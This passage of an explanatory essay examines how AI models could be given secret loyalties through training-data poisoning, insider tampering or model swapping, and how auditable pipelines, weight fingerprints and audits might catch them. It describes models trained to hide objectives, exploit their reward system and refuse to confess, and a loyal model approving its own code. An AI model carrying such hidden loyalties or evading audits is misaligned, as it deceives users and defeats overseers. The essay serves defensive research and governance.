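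In the other case, two months later, Grok 4 regularly consulted Musk's views. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites this as one reason to take the danger seriously. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. If that is right, nobody planted the behavior. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company under suspicion, and outsiders could not inspect the training data to check it.

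SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which an OpenAI engineer is charged with secretly installing a recording device. OpenAI has dismissed him. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, by DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), researchers say the alleged attempt shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. If the charge is true, at least one employee of a frontier company was willing to risk prison, but he is not accused of tampering with a model.

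These cases are too few to give a rate for either group. The public record is also skewed, because someone like Pliny wants people to know what he has done, while a company that catches an employee may prefer to deal with him quietly. A poisoning that worked as intended would not appear in the record.

### What would settle the question

Experiments could help settle some of the dispute. Researchers could repeat Souly and colleagues' work on much larger models, put those models through realistic post-training, and test behaviour more complicated than gibberish. If a few hundred public documents still produced a working backdoor, the case for outsiders being the likelier threat would be far stronger. If the backdoor disappeared, or if anything resembling a loyalty took tens of thousands of documents, most of the danger would come from people with access to the later stages of training.

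Forethought proposes contests in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to detect it. If the attackers fail, the organisers give them more access, such as letting them add data at any point in training or practise against the defenders' tests. The contests are meant to improve defences, but they could also measure how much inside access helps an attacker. Two teams would try to plant the same behaviour, one with only an outsider's access and the other with an employee's, and the organisers would compare how often each succeeded.

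Academic teams cannot test the filters that frontier companies use, because the companies keep them private. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies probe the companies' security and private firms try to poison frontier models. Published results from these exercises would be better evidence than any laboratory result about whether planted text survives the filters.

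Experiments can show who is able to poison a model, but to learn who would try, companies would have to report attempts, including failed ones, and say whether each came through the public web, a supplier, a stolen account or an employee. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where developers and national security agencies could share such information. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies send evidence about insider threats mainly to regulators in confidence, since the details could help a malicious employee, so the best evidence may never become public. Even a complete set of reports would omit undetected attempts, and would probably undercount those by insiders most, because insiders know what the company is looking for.

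## Whether auditable training pipelines would expose a planted loyalty

An insider has to poison a model on the company's own systems, and will leave traces there if the company keeps records the insider cannot alter. In an auditable training pipeline, the company records the data, code and changes that go into a model, prevents anyone from editing the record undetected, and lets other people inspect it. Inspectors could use the record to find material added without permission, but finding poison in material the company had approved would be much harder.

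### What the company would record, and who would check it

Davidson and colleagues recommend alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has hidden objectives. They want auditors to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally also the training code, the code that generated the data, the full history of changes to that code, and other relevant logs. Planting a secret loyalty may require very specific techniques, and someone who can read the code and data should find these much easier to spot.

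Davidson and colleagues prefer independent auditors from outside the company. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, they suggest giving it to an internal team and giving the outsiders less. This is better than no audit, but if the suspect is an executive, the internal team works for the suspect.

One proposal for making loyalties harder to plant is to have different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and to have several people review all the code. The head of post-training would then need an accomplice or a careless reviewer to plant one.

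Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep training data in storage that nobody can overwrite, require more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, and keep copies in different places. Companies would record the address and collection time of every web page, which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, and what each filter did to the data. Outside suppliers would provide similar records for whatever they sold.

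Suppose auditors discovered, a year after a model's release, that it favoured Corvane Ports, an invented harbour company. If they could identify the training examples responsible, the pipeline's records would show whether those examples came from a supplier, a web crawl or an employee's account, and which other models had trained on them.

Code review is becoming harder to rely on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report for the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was adding to its codebase by November 2026. The report warns that, with so much AI output, reviewers must either approve work they have not properly checked or hand the review to more AI.

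Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read roughly one in a million of all records, or fewer. These figures are for monitoring harmful behaviour and don't measure how carefully engineers review code. But if AI does most of the reviewing, a secretly loyal model could approve its own work.

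### What a fingerprint can reveal

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Suppose a toy model has four weights: 12, 50, 31 and 74. The computer multiplies each weight by its position in the list and adds the results (12×1 + 50×2 + 31×3 + 74×4 = 501). It then divides the total by 97, and the remainder, 16, is the fingerprint. If someone changes the third weight from 31 to 32, the total becomes 504 and the remainder 19. Anyone who recorded the original fingerprint can tell that the model has changed.

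Someone could easily find other weights that also give 16. Real hash functions produce much longer codes, and cryptographers design them so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same fingerprint.

Davidson and colleagues want companies to take a fingerprint of each model immediately after training, save it in several safe places and check it regularly. If the fingerprint were saved in only one place, a culprit could replace it along with the model. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to check the models running on their servers against the saved fingerprint, ideally using hardware that enforces the check.

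However, a fingerprint cannot reveal poison that was present when it was taken. Suppose an engineer adds examples favouring Corvane to the post-training data in March, and the company finishes the model and takes its fingerprint in June. Every later check will succeed, because the servers are running exactly the model the company trained. Similarly, a fingerprint of a dataset shows whether anyone has altered the data since, but not whether it was clean at the time.

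A fingerprint of the weights also would not have revealed the change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, since the weights stayed the same. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to be able to prove to users which model is running and with which system prompt.

Fingerprints are less useful during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. A company could save a copy at every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to become a major problem. Their hypothetical frontier model has 5 trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes up 10 terabytes, so copies from 100,000 steps would take up a million terabytes. The 100 trillion tokens of training text would take up only about 400 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

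The data record is only useful if it is complete. In principle, auditors could test this by repeating the training between two saved copies of the model with the recorded data and comparing the result with the later copy. If someone had used extra data, the two should differ. But large training runs do not repeat exactly, so the two would differ somewhat even if the record were complete. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want more research on making training repeatable.

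### Davidson's Plans A, B and C

In his January 2026 note for Forethought, Davidson divides research on data poisoning into three plans, based on which safeguards AI companies have.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably prevents anyone from swapping the model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
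| Suggested share of additional research effort | 40% | 55% | 5% |

Davidson suspected that frontier companies were then at Plan C. There, he thinks, swapping a widely used model for a secretly loyal one could be much easier than poisoning it. A poisoner has to influence a model that his colleagues are also training, and the loyalty then has to survive the later stages of training and the audit. Swapping the model avoids all this, because the company has audited a different model from the one it is running. Davidson gives Plan C only 5% of the effort because better machine-learning methods cannot solve what is purely a security problem. Research could still demonstrate the danger and put pressure on companies to move to Plan A or B.

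He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could help them build the recording system. But defenders would already have a strong advantage under Plan A, so research would reduce the risk by less. Plan B is most likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He gives it slightly more effort because the risk is higher and the work more urgent, although he expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end.

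If the AI Futures Project is right to expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, companies have little time to reach Plan A, which strengthens the case for researching Plan B. The short timeline is also a reason to start recording training data immediately. Models now write some of the training data for their successors, and a company that starts late may be unable to reconstruct where its older models' data came from.

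### What audits have found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) suggests that auditors' access matters a great deal. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scoring system used in training would reward, including exploiting that system's errors. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. Four teams are too few to tell how much the weights helped and how much the data did.

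In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

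The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only hold ordinary conversations. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target's internals did worse than the best black-box tools, although some helped with the models that were easiest to audit.

This seems to conflict with Banerjee and Aarne's view that white-box methods can often find backdoors that black-box tests miss. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence a tool had produced, so a better investigator might get more from the same tools. Their investigator was also a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which never saw the training data. Their results are therefore relevant to audits under Plan B, but don't show how much a complete data record would help.

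The investigator also knew there was something to find. A real auditor would not know this, and could wrongly conclude that a model has a planted loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger checked answers by hand, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts 70% of the time before they planted a loyalty in it. The version with the planted loyalty did so only 40% of the time, in a sample of 20.

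*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* notes that small open models built for research with planted loyalties have passed black-box audits. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests also recently failed to distinguish companies' production models from deliberately misaligned ones.

Checking the data is not reliable either. Banerjee and Aarne report that some poisoned data has passed filters even when the defenders knew exactly what to look for. Lamerton and Roger did find poisoned examples in their data checks, but the numbers were tiny. In the best case, five of the seven examples rated most suspicious were poisoned, and in the worst case, one of three.

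Banerjee and Aarne think it would be easier to search for data that teaches one specific behaviour than for anything harmful. Banerjee gives a short list of plausible principals, so auditors could search the record for material that favours each person on it. Such a search would probably find only the more obvious kinds of poisoned data, and it would be impossible if the company had not kept the data.

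### Cost and secrecy

Storing the data may be one of the smaller burdens. Engineers constantly change datasets and code, and they would have to wait for someone else's approval each time. Filters also remove useful material by mistake. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of a 100-trillion-token dataset, the company would lose a trillion tokens. Davidson and colleagues add that some security measures could create legal risks. Like Banerjee and Aarne, they want research into less burdensome versions, because companies are less likely to adopt measures that slow them down and more likely to drop them under pressure.

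Secrecy is a harder problem, because an audit has to be open but still surprise the culprit. Davidson suggests that companies may have to restrict knowledge of how their audits work if attackers gain a large advantage from practising against them. Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing work on the data filters among separate teams so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and would concentrate power among the few people who do understand the whole system. Those few might well include the executives whom Davidson and colleagues worry about most.

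Outside auditors could see an AI company's data and code but keep their own tests secret from the company. The company would have to trust the auditors with some of its most valuable commercial secrets, and the auditors would need enough expertise to design good tests without the company's help.

### What Banerjee and Aarne want the government to do

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will make these investments unprompted, and make four recommendations to the US government.

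Under one proposal, intelligence agencies and private security firms would stage practice attacks on AI companies. They would try to poison replicas of the companies' training systems, since an attack on a real training run could waste millions of dollars. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies, and by the third year it could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts.

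They also want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary security standards that cover data records, fingerprints and approval by several people. The lowest of the three levels would protect against criminals and disgruntled employees with up to $1 million to spend, and the highest against a state that could spend nearly $1 billion and assign 1,000 people to the attack. This scale does not fit a chief executive very well, because he can get access without a large budget or team.

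The other two recommendations are the centre for sharing information about attacks, with protection from antitrust law, and new government research programmes. The programmes would work on detecting planted behaviour, securing the computers used for training, and limiting the damage a compromised model could do. Banerjee and Aarne include limiting damage because they think developers may never be certain that a model is clean.

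### What companies and the law require

Companies' public commitments are more specific about protecting weights than about recording data. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that 11 developers' policies covered the security of model weights, which mainly protects a company against theft.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, sets out how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists training data among the critical assets that OpenAI protects from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise. For unreleased weights, it describes encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logs. Protecting data from unauthorised access would not stop an employee who is authorised to change it, and is not a promise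 to keep a tamper-proof record. It is unclear whether any developer has publicly promised to keep one.

The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A deliberately planted loyalty has no category of its own. The closest is loss of control, which includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user. But a model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive might not count as evading the developer's controls if it is doing what the chief executive wants.

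In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) as a goal to work towards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures to contain models during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely once employees start using them. The company now also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These measures mainly address what a model might do, but reviewers could also check who had changed its training data.

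### Whether the controls can bind an executive

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to seizing power, but they still think the safeguards are worth having. Removing them becomes harder as a company adopts more of them and justifies them well, and a leader might never consider a coup unless he saw a clear opportunity. He also could not remove every safeguard alone, since some, such as government oversight, depend on people outside the company.

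By this reasoning, a safeguard's value against an executive depends heavily on who controls it. Requiring two people to approve a change does little if both report to him. A log on the company's own servers is not much better if he can order someone to switch it off. If outside auditors receive a copy of the log as the company writes it, they will see if he stops the logging, but they also need a way to respond.

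Davidson and colleagues want governments to require the safeguards they propose through purchasing contracts, regulation and legislation. Purchasing contracts may be the quickest route because they do not need a new law. An army could refuse to buy any model without a complete training record, and the developer's chief executive could not waive that condition.
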